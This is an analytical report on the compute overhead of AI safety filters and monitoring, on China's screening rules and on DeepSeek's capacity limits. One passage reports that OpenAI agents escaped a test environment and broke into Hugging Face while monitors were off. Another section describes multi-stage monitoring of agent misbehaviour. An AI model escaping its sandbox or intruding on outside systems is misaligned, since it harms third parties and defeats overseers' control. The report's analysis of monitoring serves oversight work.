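There is little evidence that the cheapest version is also the safest. Testers found 13 serious failures in the old system and 2, 5 and 1 in the three versions that followed, with a different number of attempts each time. These counts are too small to rank the last three versions, but they show no sign that the cheaper filters are worse. The final version also ran for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, where it scored requests without acting on them.

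### How probes work

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use. A probe is a very small classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for harm. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds only this multiplication and addition.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the computation needed for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, assuming it has 46 layers with 4,096 numbers each. A probe on every layer needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. The probe also doesn't have to process the prompt again, and prompts made up 97% of the text the classifiers processed in Anthropic's 2025 estimate.

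A probe in live use has to score every token, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange, and a harmful answer may begin with several harmless paragraphs. The team therefore gave most weight in training to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, so that a harmless opening counted for little. This avoids the need for exact token-by-token labels, which the Qwen team had to produce for Qwen3Guard-Stream. Training also averaged the score over 16 tokens, so that one odd token would not raise an alarm. In live use the probe keeps a running average instead, which requires storing only one number.

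The team tested a probe for Claude Sonnet 4 on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people trying to get past the filters. With every classifier set to the same low rate of false alarms, the probe missed about 1.4% of attacks. It caught more than the small classifier from the cascade and nearly as many as the Haiku-sized one. Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku-sized classifier worked best, because the two tended to make different mistakes. The final version averages them for the 5.5% of traffic that the probe passes on to the larger classifier. The probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often, which would annoy chemists and biology students if a lab used it alone.

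*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces cascades to Viola and Jones, who in 2001 sped up object detection in images by rejecting most candidates with a step that took little compute. The paper also cites earlier work in which a probe followed by a language model kept most of the language model's accuracy while using little more compute than the probe alone.

### The limits of probes

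A probe's weights are fitted to one model's activations, so a lab has to refit and retest the probe whenever it changes the model. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) tests reuse without refitting. It fits simple probes to base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, and applies them to the finished chatbots. In the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.2 families, the base model's probe caught at most about 7 percentage points fewer harmful prompts than one fitted to the chatbot itself. In the Gemma 3 family, it caught 17.5% of them, compared with 75% for the chatbot's own probe. A lab that reused an old probe without testing it could lose most of its screening without noticing.

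Refitting a probe can take little data. Llorente-Saguer used only 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts per model. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the best probes caught 80% of harmful ones on average across 12 small models, while a separate 9-billion-parameter guard model caught 30% at the same false-alarm rate. But the test used single, cleanly worded English prompts, which are easy for any classifier. Anthropic's probe had far more training data and still needed a larger classifier behind it.

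Probes may also miss kinds of harm that were not in their training data. OpenAI has taken a precaution against this when monitoring AI agents.

### Monitoring agents costs more

OpenAI's newer overhead figure is for AI agents, models that use tools such as a web browser or run code on their own. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published that August, puts the overhead of the company's expanded monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. The figure covers training and testing inside the company, and OpenAI says the overhead varies a great deal between workloads.

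The table puts the two labs' figures on the same scale, taking OpenAI's 16% as a share of serving compute.

| What the lab screened | Overhead | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January 2025: chemical-weapons filters on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.7% | 19% |
| OpenAI, October 2025: safety reasoning, highest figure among some launches | 19% | 16% |
| Anthropic, January 2026: weapons filters on Claude Opus 4.0 | about 1% | about 1% |
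| OpenAI, August 2026: monitoring of agents in training and tests | about 20% | about 17% |

The agent monitoring also starts with probes on every token, so the later stages must account for the extra compute. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists three: a model that reviews flagged activity, an agent that investigates it, and a further automated investigation. According to Diario TI's Spanish-language news report *OpenAI*, the investigating agent can read everything the monitored agent has done and run its own code. OpenAI also sends a random 5% of unflagged traffic to the reviewing model because it is still checking whether probes recognise unfamiliar bad behaviour. If the reviewer used as much compute per exchange as the monitored model, this sample alone would add almost 5% to compute use.

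OpenAI has since extended monitoring to customers. Its *Safety overview* (2026), released with the GPT-6 Astra model in September, reports monitoring on all outside use of Astra that involves tools, "with significant compute cost", but gives no percentage. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described monitoring in most internal and external settings. Narrow chat filters now take far less compute than they did, but a lab that sells agents and wants to watch them closely may still face an overhead close to 20%.

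OpenAI had earlier concentrated its monitoring on the workloads it considered riskiest. According to Diario TI, the Hugging Face incident began in internal tests where the misbehaviour monitors were not running. OpenAI does not blame a shortage of compute for that gap, but the incident shows the risk of saving compute by not monitoring traffic that seems safe.

### Classifiers that run on ordinary processors

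A lab can also run the cheap check on ordinary server processors (CPUs) instead of GPUs. CPUs are too slow for a large guard model but fast enough for a small classifier. The simplest kind counts the words in a prompt, gives more weight to rare ones, and looks for combinations common in harmful prompts. In tests by Majhi and colleagues, the best of these came within one point of a GPU guard's F1 score on familiar kinds of attack, at about a fifth of the cost.

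They make confident mistakes on unfamiliar attacks because they give almost no weight to words that never appeared in the training data. Sending 20% of unfamiliar prompts to a GPU model raised the F1 score of the three-stage chain only from 43.5 to 57.3.

Small neural networks are a middle option. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) used Llama Guard 3 8B, a guard model from Meta, to label about 97,000 prompts from public datasets, then trained much smaller models to reproduce its labels, a method called distillation. One of these models took about 24 milliseconds per prompt on a CPU. At that speed, a processor handling one prompt at a time could screen about 3.6 million a day, so a service with 100 million prompts a day would need about 28 processors, plus spare capacity for busy hours.

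The small models matched Llama Guard on adversarial prompts within the margin of error, but the larger guards did better on a cleaner reference set. The small models take only prompts as input, so a lab that relied on them would need something else to check answers. A probe would use the least compute.

### What a lab short of chips could copy

The cascade is the easiest part to copy, and a lab can build one from free models. Running Qwen3Guard's 8B model on all traffic to a chatbot the size of DeepSeek-V3 would add an estimated 21.6% to the compute used for answers. If the 0.6B model screened everything and the 8B model checked only the 10% that the smaller model flagged, the overhead would fall to about 3.8%. If a broader filter flagged 30% of traffic, the overhead for the same pair would be about 8%. Using a probe as the first screen and passing 5.5% of traffic to the 8B model would reduce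 the overhead to about 1.2%.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models are less useful to a lab short of compute. They come in two sizes, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them, and a Chinese lab could have them apply its own written policy. But OpenAI warns that they take a lot of time and compute, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can do better.

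The probe method is public too, including the training formula, the 16-token window and the weights for combining the two scores. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot train their own models, so they have access to the activations. The engineering is harder, because the serving software has to pass activations from every layer to the probe while the model writes. Cunningham and colleagues found that using fewer layers gave worse results. Their paper lists 14 people who worked on the probe and classifier infrastructure, and a lab struggling to keep its service running may not have engineers to spare for that.

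Good data and testing take money and staff as well. Anthropic generated its training examples with a version of Claude that had no safety training, bought harmless examples from contractors, and paid outside testers $95,000 in the first bug bounty. It has not released the classifiers, and Sharma and colleagues withheld some details for security reasons. A lab could skip outside testing and still have a cheap filter, but it would not know how much the filter missed.

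These methods could have helped only so much in past shortages because of when they were published. When DeepSeek ran short of capacity in early 2025, Anthropic's published overhead was 23.7%. The design with 1% overhead became public in January 2026, so Zhipu and Moonshot could have used it that year only if they had time to build it.

None of these classifiers is designed for Chinese political rules. Anthropic's filters cover weapons, the first step of OpenAI's review covers domains such as biology and self-harm, and da Cruz Filho and colleagues left out elections and disinformation. A Chinese lab would have to write its own definitions to follow Chinese law and label its own examples before it could train a political check that uses little compute.

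## The screening that Chinese law requires

Chinese law holds the operator of a public chatbot responsible for banned content but leaves the choice of filter almost entirely to the operator. None of the main rules requires a guard model on live traffic. A lab could probably meet the written requirements with a keyword list, which needs no GPUs, and a chatbot trained to refuse, but it would still be liable for banned content that got past the list.

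### The rules in force

Two central government regulations are binding. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect in August 2023 and cover services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued them with six other government bodies. The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) have applied since January 2023, and their definitions cover question-and-answer dialogue as well as face swapping and synthetic voices.

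Most of the detail is in two technical documents. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), numbered TC260-003, was written by the committee responsible for China's cybersecurity standards. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, is the national standard developed from it and took effect in November 2025. The "T" marks a recommended standard, so departing from it is not an offence in itself, but it matters because its stated purpose is to support the registration and testing of public services. It does not formally withdraw the 2024 document, but a lab registering today would presumably work from the newer text.

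The labs know these rules well. DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba's cloud company helped draft the 2025 standard, and Zhipu helped draft the 2024 document. Moonshot is not listed as a drafter of either.

The main new rules of 2026 cover chatbots that imitate a human companion. *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI* (Picozza, 2026) reports that the December 2025 draft required providers to recognise extreme emotional distress or addiction and intervene. The final rules took effect in July 2026 (South China Morning Post, *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*, 2026). A keyword list can find the word "suicide", but recognising distress that a user never names requires a model that can interpret meaning. If the final rules kept this duty, providers of companion apps have a legal reason to run such a model during conversations. Ordinary assistants may fall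 outside the rules.

### What has to run on live traffic

The clearest duty is to check what users type. The 2024 document requires safety testing of user input "during all conversations". The 2025 standard omits that phrase but still requires providers to check input using methods such as keywords and classification models, and to monitor it continuously for attacks on the model.

Providers must also suspend users who repeatedly enter banned material. The 2024 document set the limit at three violations in a row or five in a day. The 2025 standard lets each provider choose the number, as long as it publishes the rule. A lab that checked only a random sample of prompts could not reliably count violations in a row, so this duty implies checking nearly every prompt. But a weak filter makes the duty easier to meet, because the lab doesn't count violations that the filter misses.

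The rules on answers are looser. The deep synthesis provisions require providers to review both user input and generated results, by "technical measures or manual methods". They set no minimum share of traffic to review and do not require the review to finish before the user sees the answer. They also require a library of features for identifying illegal content but set no minimum size for it. The 2025 standard requires live checks on answers only for models that run on the user's own device, and a keyword list is enough for those checks.

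This matters for a lab short of chips because checking answers can take a lot of compute. Several ways to weaken a filter, such as deleting an answer after displaying it or checking only some answers, do not clearly break any of these rules.

The Interim Measures also require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. A lab that screens less will discover less and have fewer reports to file. The measures partly close this loophole by making providers legally responsible as producers of online content, whether or not they noticed the problem.

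Human monitoring takes no GPU time. The number of monitoring staff must suit the size of the service. Their listed duties are to follow national policy and analyse complaints, and they are not required to read conversations as they happen.

### Tests before launch

Most of the numbers in the two technical documents apply to tests that a lab runs before registering a service, and again after important updates to the model. The tests cover 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion or harming the national image. Nine are forms of discrimination. The rest are commercial violations, harm to other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

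| Item | 2024 document | 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | At least 10,000 entries, updated weekly (recommended) | Same figures, in a reference appendix |
| Questions that test answers for the 31 risks | At least 2,000, updated monthly (recommended) | Same figures, in a reference appendix |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500, updated monthly (recommended) | Same figures, in a reference appendix |
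| Questions the model should answer | At least 500, updated monthly (recommended) | Same figures, in a reference appendix |
| Answers free of the 31 risks | At least 90% (required) | At least 90%, in the main text |
| Refusals of questions it should refuse | At least 95% (required) | Same figure, in a reference appendix |
| Refusals of questions it should answer | At most 5% (required) | Same figure, in a reference appendix |

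The keyword list must cover the 17 political and discrimination risks, with at least 200 entries for each political risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination. These quotas total 2,500 entries, so a lab can choose the other 7,500 of the required 10,000. In both documents, the list is mainly a tool for assessment. Neither document applies the 10,000 figure to the live filter, though a lab would naturally use the same list there. The classification models covering all 31 risks are also meant for cleaning training data and grading test answers.

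To pass the 2025 tests, a lab draws at least 1,000 questions for human grading and 1,000 for automatic grading, plus 300 from each of the two refusal sets. The total of about 2,600 answers is tiny compared with a public chatbot's daily traffic. In each content test, up to 100 of the 1,000 answers may contain a listed risk.

The 90% rule applies to the model's raw output. Both documents define "model-generated content" as what the model produces before any other processing, so on a literal reading a lab has to reach 90% through training, and switching off its output filters would not change the score.

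The appendix to the 2025 standard is much less strict in how it assesses live input checks. An assessor reads the technical documents to see whether a detection mechanism exists, checks that the suspension rule is public, and interviews the monitoring staff. The appendix sets no minimum catch rate, so a lab could replace a large guard model with a small one and still pass this part of the assessment.

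### Whether a keyword list is enough

The wording of the 2025 standard allows a provider to use a keyword list as its only live input check. The English translation, "keywords, classification models, and other means shall be adopted", could suggest that a provider needs all of them. But the Chinese original, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), follows the two methods with *děng*, roughly "and the like", which commonly closes a list of examples. The appendix is clearer because it introduces the same two methods with the word for "for example".

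Checking text against a list of 10,000 terms needs only ordinary processors, because standard matching software reads the text once however long the list is. Labs could also use the same list to scan answers, which would count as a technical measure under the deep synthesis provisions.

The tests for over-blocking make a crude keyword list harder to justify. A model may refuse no more than 5% of the test questions it should answer, which cover China's political system, ethnic groups, history and national heroes. A list that blocked every mention of Xinjiang or the Cultural Revolution would stop many innocent questions. The documents limit refusals by the model but don't specify whether a block by a separate filter counts as one. If it does, a lab has to keep its list narrow and train the model to refuse the questions the list misses.

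A bigger weakness of keyword lists is that they can miss a question when the user misspells a name, uses a homophone or describes an event without naming it, and the lab remains responsible for the answer. DeepSeek, for example, follows its keyword match with a review by its own large model, which is more than the 2025 standard requires of a live service. The rules also seem to leave companies a lot of discretion, since Baidu's chatbot blocked far more political questions than Doubao in the tests by Ablove and colleagues, although both were subject to the same rules.

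A keyword list, a well-trained model and a few monitoring staff would probably satisfy the written requirements. A lab might still run a guard model because it fears how the regulator will respond when prohibited content reaches users.

### Registration and penalties

Under the Interim Measures, a service "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithms with the regulator. The measures do not define the phrase, but a chatbot open to the public is an obvious candidate. TC260 lets a lab assess itself or hire an outside assessor. In a self-assessment, the lab's legal representative and its heads of safety assessment and legal assessment must all sign the report. Failing a requirement does not automatically disqualify the application, since the lab can explain the failure and describe a plan to fix it.

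A lab must assess the service again after an important update to its model. Neither document defines "important" or mentions changes to the filter, so a lab that switched to a smaller guard model without changing the chatbot could argue that it did not need a new assessment. The deep synthesis provisions do require an assessment for new products and functions, but weakening a filter doesn't really add a function.

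The Interim Measures set no fines of their own, so authorities punish violations under the Cybersecurity Law and other statutes. Where those don't cover a violation, the authorities can issue warnings, criticise a company publicly or order corrections. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. Serious violations can also lead to criminal charges. Under the deep synthesis provisions, regulators who find a large security risk can also ask a company to stop registering new users. That would do less harm to a lab that had already limited sign-ups for lack of chips, but a full suspension would cost the lab far more than it saved on GPUs by cutting its filters.

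The law makes no exception for shortages of computing power. The Interim Measures require "safe, stable, and sustained services", so a lab that turns users away may not be meeting this requirement, although the measures set no figure for availability. The 2024 document also required providers to assess whether their supply of chips and computing power was continuous and stable, but the 2025 standard has no such clause. A regulator is probably more likely to punish banned political content than a long queue, which gives a lab another reason to ration access before it cuts back its political filter.

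### Enforcement in 2026

China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) describes tougher enforcement in 2026, driven by rules on labelling AI-generated content and rules for particular sectors. EFE's *China sanciona a plataformas digitales por no etiquetar contenido generado con IA* (2026) reports that in April the CAC announced action against three ByteDance products: Jianying, Jimeng AI and Maoxiang, a chatbot app built around fictional characters. The regulator ordered corrections and severe punishment for the people responsible, but the offence was missing labels. The case confirms that the CAC still enforces the Interim Measures against chatbots.

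A wider campaign against AI misuse was more relevant to filtering. By early September, the regulator had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and dealt with over 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The published cases included platforms hosting AI characters whose dialogue was sexually explicit or harmful to minors. The authorities punished these platforms for what a model had written, but the platforms may have wanted that content, in which case a weak filter was not the problem.

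The campaign also put pressure on the large chatbots. The CAC said that the operators of Doubao, Qwen, Tencent's Yuanbao and Baidu's Ernie Bot had tightened their review of training data and answers. Beijing's regulators directed platforms to detect new variants of banned material, which a fixed keyword list detects poorly. These claims come from the regulator through Xinhua, the state news agency, and have no independent check. They do suggest that regulators expect more than the standard's minimum.

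Neither case involved a penalty for a filter failure in a general-purpose chatbot. Regulators may have handled such failures privately, since they need not publish warnings or orders to correct a problem. The translators of the 2025 standard, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that authorities can enforce its stricter measures, because competition is fierce and Chinese companies release models quickly.

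### What the rules leave out

The Interim Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they do not cover services offered only abroad. The deep synthesis provisions define their scope by activity rather than audience, so they might still cover a service that a lab runs from China for foreigners. Chinese law therefore protects foreign users least, and their screening would also weaken the most if a lab saved compute by moving to the smallest Qwen3Guard.

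The rules only partly cover access for business developers. The Interim Measures count a company that offers generative AI through a programming interface as a provider, but they exempt companies that use the technology without serving the public, such as a bank using a model for internal paperwork. A public app built on the same model is not exempt. The measures do not specify whether the lab or the app's developer has to run the filter, so each could leave it to the other. The 2024 document required anyone building on another company's model to choose a registered one, but the 2025 standard omits this requirement.

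Downloaded weights are a larger gap. A person who runs a model privately offers no service to the public, and none of the four texts requires developers to attach a filter to the files they publish. For models on users' devices, the 2025 standard requires official activation, a security module and regular keyword updates. Those rules suit an assistant built into a phone, but a plain file of weights has no activation step.

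The rules cover dangerous misuse weakly. The 2024 document recommends that providers watch for models that help people write malware or create biological or chemical weapons, but it includes no test or quota for either. The 2025 standard doesn't mention these risks. Some requests would fall under broader headings, such as promoting terrorism or endangering someone's health, but the test questions that a model should refuse need to cover only political and discrimination risks. A model that explained how to make a nerve agent could meet every numerical requirement in the standard, provided the test questions didn't cover nerve agents. If a compute shortage forced a lab to cut screening, it could therefore cut misuse screening with less legal risk than political screening.

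## DeepSeek's capacity limits in early 2025 and since

DeepSeek ran short of serving capacity within weeks of releasing its reasoning model, R1. It limited sign-ups and stopped selling credit to developers in early 2025, and it rationed access again in 2026. The company announced most of these steps and usually gave a reason. It has announced no change to its filters, so the evidence about them comes from outsiders.

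### Five weeks in early 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 on its website and through its paid developer interface (API), and published the weights under a licence that allows commercial use (DeepSeek, 2025). The company had launched its phone app less than two weeks earlier. Silicon UK's *DeepSeek Ends Promotional API Pricing Amidst Demand Surge* reports, citing the tracking firm Aicpb.com, that the app had 21 million daily users three weeks after its launch, compared with 1.46 million for ChatGPT after 20 days.

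In late January DeepSeek restricted new sign-ups and blamed malicious attacks on its service, while Silicon UK attributed the restriction to strong demand. Both may be right. An attack can overload the machines that handle log-ins and network traffic while the GPUs still have spare capacity, so the sign-up limit is fairly weak evidence of a chip shortage.

By 6 February 2025, after two weeks of server trouble, DeepSeek had stopped letting developers add money to their API accounts, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek temporarily suspends API service top-ups*. The company blamed "current server resource constraints" in a notice quoted in Engadget's *DeepSeek limits model access due to overwhelming server demand*. Developers could still spend their existing credit, so the suspension limited paid usage to the credit DeepSeek had already sold and would reduce it only as balances ran out.

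Two days later, DeepSeek raised the API price of V3, its general-purpose model. The price of a million input tokens rose from $0.14 to $0.27, and a million output tokens cost $1.10, about four times as much as before. Silicon UK links the increase to the surge in demand. Ning (2025), in *DeepSeek Halts API Service*, describes a discount due to end at midnight on 8 February, so the increase is poor evidence of rationing. DeepSeek could have extended the discount, but it had little reason to do so while it was turning customers away.

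DeepSeek reopened top-ups on 25 February, after suspending them for nearly three weeks. The Japan Times reports that a company representative warned customers in a WeChat group that servers would remain constrained during the day. DeepSeek then offered discounts at night, when it had chips to spare. It ended those discounts in September 2025, according to its customer email *Important Update* (2025), which also set new prices of $0.56 per million input tokens and $1.12 per million output tokens.

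### How DeepSeek used its chips

Around 1 March 2025 DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), an unusually detailed account of its serving system. It covers the 24 hours ending at noon on 28 February, three days after top-ups reopened. The company ran V3 and R1 on nodes of eight H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip made for the Chinese market.

| Measure | Figure for the 24 hours |
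|---|---|
| Nodes in use at the peak | 278 (2,224 chips) |
| Nodes in use on average | 226.75 (1,814 chips) |
| Input tokens | 608 billion |
| Input tokens served from cache | 342 billion (56.3%) |
| Output tokens | 168 billion |
| Cost at an assumed $2 per chip-hour | $87,072 |

During the day, DeepSeek used all these nodes to answer users. At night, when fewer people were online, it moved some of them to research and training. On average, 51 nodes (about 410 chips), or 18% of the peak fleet, were doing work other than serving. Research and training therefore competed with users for these chips mostly when demand was low. If DeepSeek had other clusters that only trained models, it was also choosing research over shorter queues during the day. The account covers only the serving nodes, so it doesn't show whether such clusters existed.

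DeepSeek gives no separate figure for filters, but the estimates for Qwen3Guard allow a rough guess. A 0.6B guard that read every token once would have used about 1.6% as much compute as generating the answers, or roughly 29 of the 1,814 chips. The 8B version would have needed about 390, almost as many as DeepSeek lent to other work.

These estimates assume that the guard keeps a cache as good as the chatbot's. Without a cache, the guard would have to process all 776 billion tokens, 1.8 times as many as the 434 billion uncached tokens that the chatbot processed.

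Output also made up a much larger share of DeepSeek's traffic than of Kimi's. Kimi's users sent 47 tokens for every token they received, while DeepSeek's sent fewer than four. Excluding cached input, answers made up 39% of the tokens DeepSeek processed. If DeepSeek had been screening both prompts and answers, switching to prompts alone would have cut the number of tokens read by a guard model with caching by more than a third. The same change would have reduced Moonshot's screening work much less.

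A guard must also be fast to keep up with such efficient serving. DeepSeek reported that a node generated about 14,800 tokens a second in decode, or 1,850 per chip. If each guard chip processed 2,705 tokens a second, as in the HaloGuard 2.0 test, a lab would need about two guard chips for every three chips generating answers. That test probably left the guard chip partly idle, so the real requirement should be far lower. But a lab that set up its guard carelessly could easily use hundreds of chips to run it.

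### Whether DeepSeek could have sold the chips it saved

If DeepSeek had billed every token at R1's price, it would have earned $562,027 that day, more than six times the assumed cost of the chips. It earned much less because the website and app were free, V3 was cheaper than R1, and prices fell at night, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025).

Paid API traffic was therefore the most profitable use of the chips, yet DeepSeek stopped selling new API credit for 19 days in February while keeping the free chatbot open. This weakens the revenue motive for cutting filters, because any chips freed during that time could only have served free users or developers spending old balances. Shortening queues remained a strong motive, since the app kept showing users messages that its servers were busy.

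### What happened to screening

DeepSeek kept at least some of its political screening running during the surge in early 2025 and in the weeks after it. In late January, while the company was limiting sign-ups, journalists who tried the app saw it begin to answer politically sensitive questions and then remove the text mid-display, so an output filter was running at the time. In March, when DeepSeek still expected daytime strain, Ablove and colleagues found that the chatbot was blocking questions at the input as well as deleting answers.

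It is harder to tell whether the screening got weaker. A deleted answer shows that a filter caught something, but not how much it missed or how much traffic it checked. The app launched so soon before the surge that there was little time to measure its filters beforehand. Journalists also asked mostly political questions, so their reports would not have shown whether DeepSeek had reduced its checks for dangerous requests.

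DeepSeek's output filter usually deleted an answer after the model had written most of it, which suggests that DeepSeek had not tuned the filter to save compute. Blocked answers were probably a tiny part of the traffic, though, so fixing this may not have been worth an engineer's time.

DeepSeek's API was a different product from its app. The API documentation lists the stop code content_filter for filtered output and insufficient_system_resource for exhausted capacity. Both appear in the same field of the reply, so a program can count them without reading any text.

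The documentation describes content_filter only for output. DeepSeek's *Error Codes* lists seven request errors, and none is for a prompt that breaks content rules, but the web chatbot blocked some prompts before writing anything. Either DeepSeek checked prompts less strictly on the API, or it reported a blocked prompt under the output code.

DeepSeek screens API traffic in some form. Developers can attach an identifier for each of their users, which DeepSeek uses for content-safety handling and to keep one user's load separate from another's. Identifying users this way would help a provider suspend people who repeatedly enter banned material, as the Chinese standard requires.

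The best available evidence about the filters would be a developer's log of the stop codes content_filter and insufficient_system_resource from January and February 2025, but no one seems to have published one. If the log showed content_filter becoming rarer as insufficient_system_resource became more common, with the same mix of prompts, that would suggest DeepSeek was filtering less when it was short of compute. Published safety tests of R1 can help only if they were run on DeepSeek's hosted service, because the downloaded weights come without its filters.

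DeepSeek's known cuts were limits on new accounts and new API credit, waits behind busy messages, and a discount that it let lapse. It also advises developers who send requests too quickly to switch temporarily to another provider, such as OpenAI. Customers notice these measures immediately, but they would hardly notice a weaker misuse filter, and DeepSeek would have no reason to announce one to them or to its regulator. The public record would therefore look much the same whether or not DeepSeek had weakened its filter.

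### V4 and the shortage of 2026

DeepSeek (2026) previewed its next generation of models, V4, on 24 April in two sizes, Pro with 49 billion active parameters and Flash with 13 billion. In a statement quoted by Geo News (2026), the company said Pro cost up to 12 times as much as Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity". DeepSeek expected Pro's price to fall sharply in the second half of the year, once large numbers of servers with Huawei's Ascend 950 chips came into use. The South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek expected limited throughput until then.

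Waiting for Huawei was also risky. American export controls keep Nvidia's most advanced chips out of China, and separate controls on chipmaking equipment limit how many Ascend chips Huawei can make.

Screening with the same guard takes relatively more compute when the chatbot is smaller, so the overhead also differs between the two sizes. The table shows the size of each Qwen3Guard model divided by the active parameters of DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek is not known to use Qwen3Guard, so the figures only illustrate the scale.

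| Guard | Overhead on V3 | Overhead on V4 Pro | Overhead on V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1.6% | 1.2% | 4.6% |
| 4B | 10.8% | 8.2% | 31% |
| 8B | 21.6% | 16% | 62% |

A lab that ran the 8B guard on all its traffic could serve about 54% more answers on Flash, and about 15% more on Pro, by switching to the 0.6B version. A smaller guard therefore helps most on popular models that take little compute to run.

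On 4 August DeepSeek reported degraded performance on the Flash API, according to TMTPost's Chinese news item *DeepSeek API出现性能下降情况，现已恢复*. OpenCode, a platform for AI coding agents, told its users the same day that Flash was short of capacity because of unprecedented traffic. DeepSeek fixed the problem within hours.

DeepSeek raised its prices less than two weeks later. It had been planning separate peak and off-peak rates since at least the start of July, a change that DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (2026) compares to electricity pricing. It published the new prices on 13 August, when it released the final version of V4 Pro. *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026) gives the changes in dollars per million output tokens.

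| Model | Before 16 August | New peak price | New off-peak price |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Flash | $0.28 | $1.32 | $0.66 |
| V4 Pro | $0.87 | $3.96 | $1.98 |

DeepSeek said it charged more at peak hours "to allocate resources more reasonably". Peak hours run from 9 a.m. to noon and from 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. in Beijing, which are China's office hours and also when the serving nodes were busiest in 2025. The old Pro price already included a 75% cut that DeepSeek had made permanent in May. Undoing that cut gives a launch price of about $3.48, so by August the peak price was higher than at launch, although DeepSeek had predicted a sharp fall. Either Huawei's chips were arriving too slowly or demand had grown faster than supply.

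DeepSeek raised its prices most steeply for input served from cache. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026) reports that the price of Pro's cached input went from 0.025 yuan per million tokens to 0.3 yuan at peak hours, a rise of 1,100%. Cached tokens need little arithmetic, but the cache takes up storage and memory. The increase may mean that DeepSeek was short of storage or memory as well as computing speed, or the percentage may be large only because the old price was close to zero. If storage or memory was short, removing a guard would help less than the overhead figures suggest, since even an 8B guard's weights take up only 16 gigabytes.

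### The limits of November 2026

On Sunday 15 November 2026 DeepSeek limited its free app and website. Users could no longer resume long conversations that had been inactive for more than seven days, could enter only about 40,000 Chinese characters at a time, and had a daily quota, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek users report chat limits as the service cites capacity constraints* (2026). The company told users that it lacked computing capacity for the old conversations. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026) reports that some people reached the daily quota in under two hours and others lost a conversation after only 72 hours.

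南方都市报's *因算力不足DeepSeek限定对话额度，近期故障了10次* (2026), a report in a Guangdong newspaper, counts ten faults in DeepSeek's service since the start of October, while TechNode counts eight. Most slowed answers or made some requests fail. The worst, on 15 October, affected the app, website and API for more than four hours, and DeepSeek gave API customers credit as compensation.

The technology site IT Home (IT之家) reports in *算力承压* (2026) that the paid Flash API was available 99.46% of the time from August to October, which means about 12 hours of downtime. It also cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. OpenRouter's customers used 33.6 trillion tokens of V4.1 Flash, the newer version of the small model, in one week of October. That is 4.8 trillion a day, six times what DeepSeek's whole service handled on the day it described in 2025, though other companies'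 servers may have handled some of this traffic.

According to an analysis cited by the Guangdong newspaper, closing idle conversations frees the GPU memory their caches occupy. But in 2025 DeepSeek kept its cache on disk, where a week-old conversation costs much less to store. Closing old conversations may instead save compute, because once a conversation's cache is gone, the model has to reread the whole history before answering a new message. DeepSeek has not said which explanation is correct.

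This time the change affected free users, while paying developers kept separate rules. In February 2025, DeepSeek had stopped taking payments from developers and left the free chatbot open. Its finances had changed since then. Rai reported in August that DeepSeek was raising a large amount of money and preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had investors to satisfy. In 2026 it could also sell the chip-hours it saved, which gave it a stronger revenue motive than in 2025 to use screening that needs less compute.

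Rationing also reduces screening work without any change to the filters. Shorter prompts give the filters less text to process, and users who have reached their daily quota send nothing to check. If DeepSeek turned away a tenth of its traffic, it would save about a tenth of the compute it uses for both answering and screening. Removing the filter from the remaining traffic would save only screening compute.

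The reports on the November limits describe no change in what the chatbot refuses. One user in City News Service's *How China's AI Boyfriends Ran Into DeepSeek's Server Bill*, who uses the chatbot for romantic role-play, found it less restricted than AI companion apps. She already preferred it before the limits, so her remark can't show that the shortage loosened the chatbot's filters. The July rules for companion apps could also explain the difference.

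Two days before the limits, DeepSeek gave developers API access to the app's other features, including web search, file reading and voice. The Guangdong newspaper points out that a developer could now build an almost exact copy of the app. Users who had run out of quota might move to such copies, where the only filters would be any that DeepSeek runs on its API and any that the developer added.

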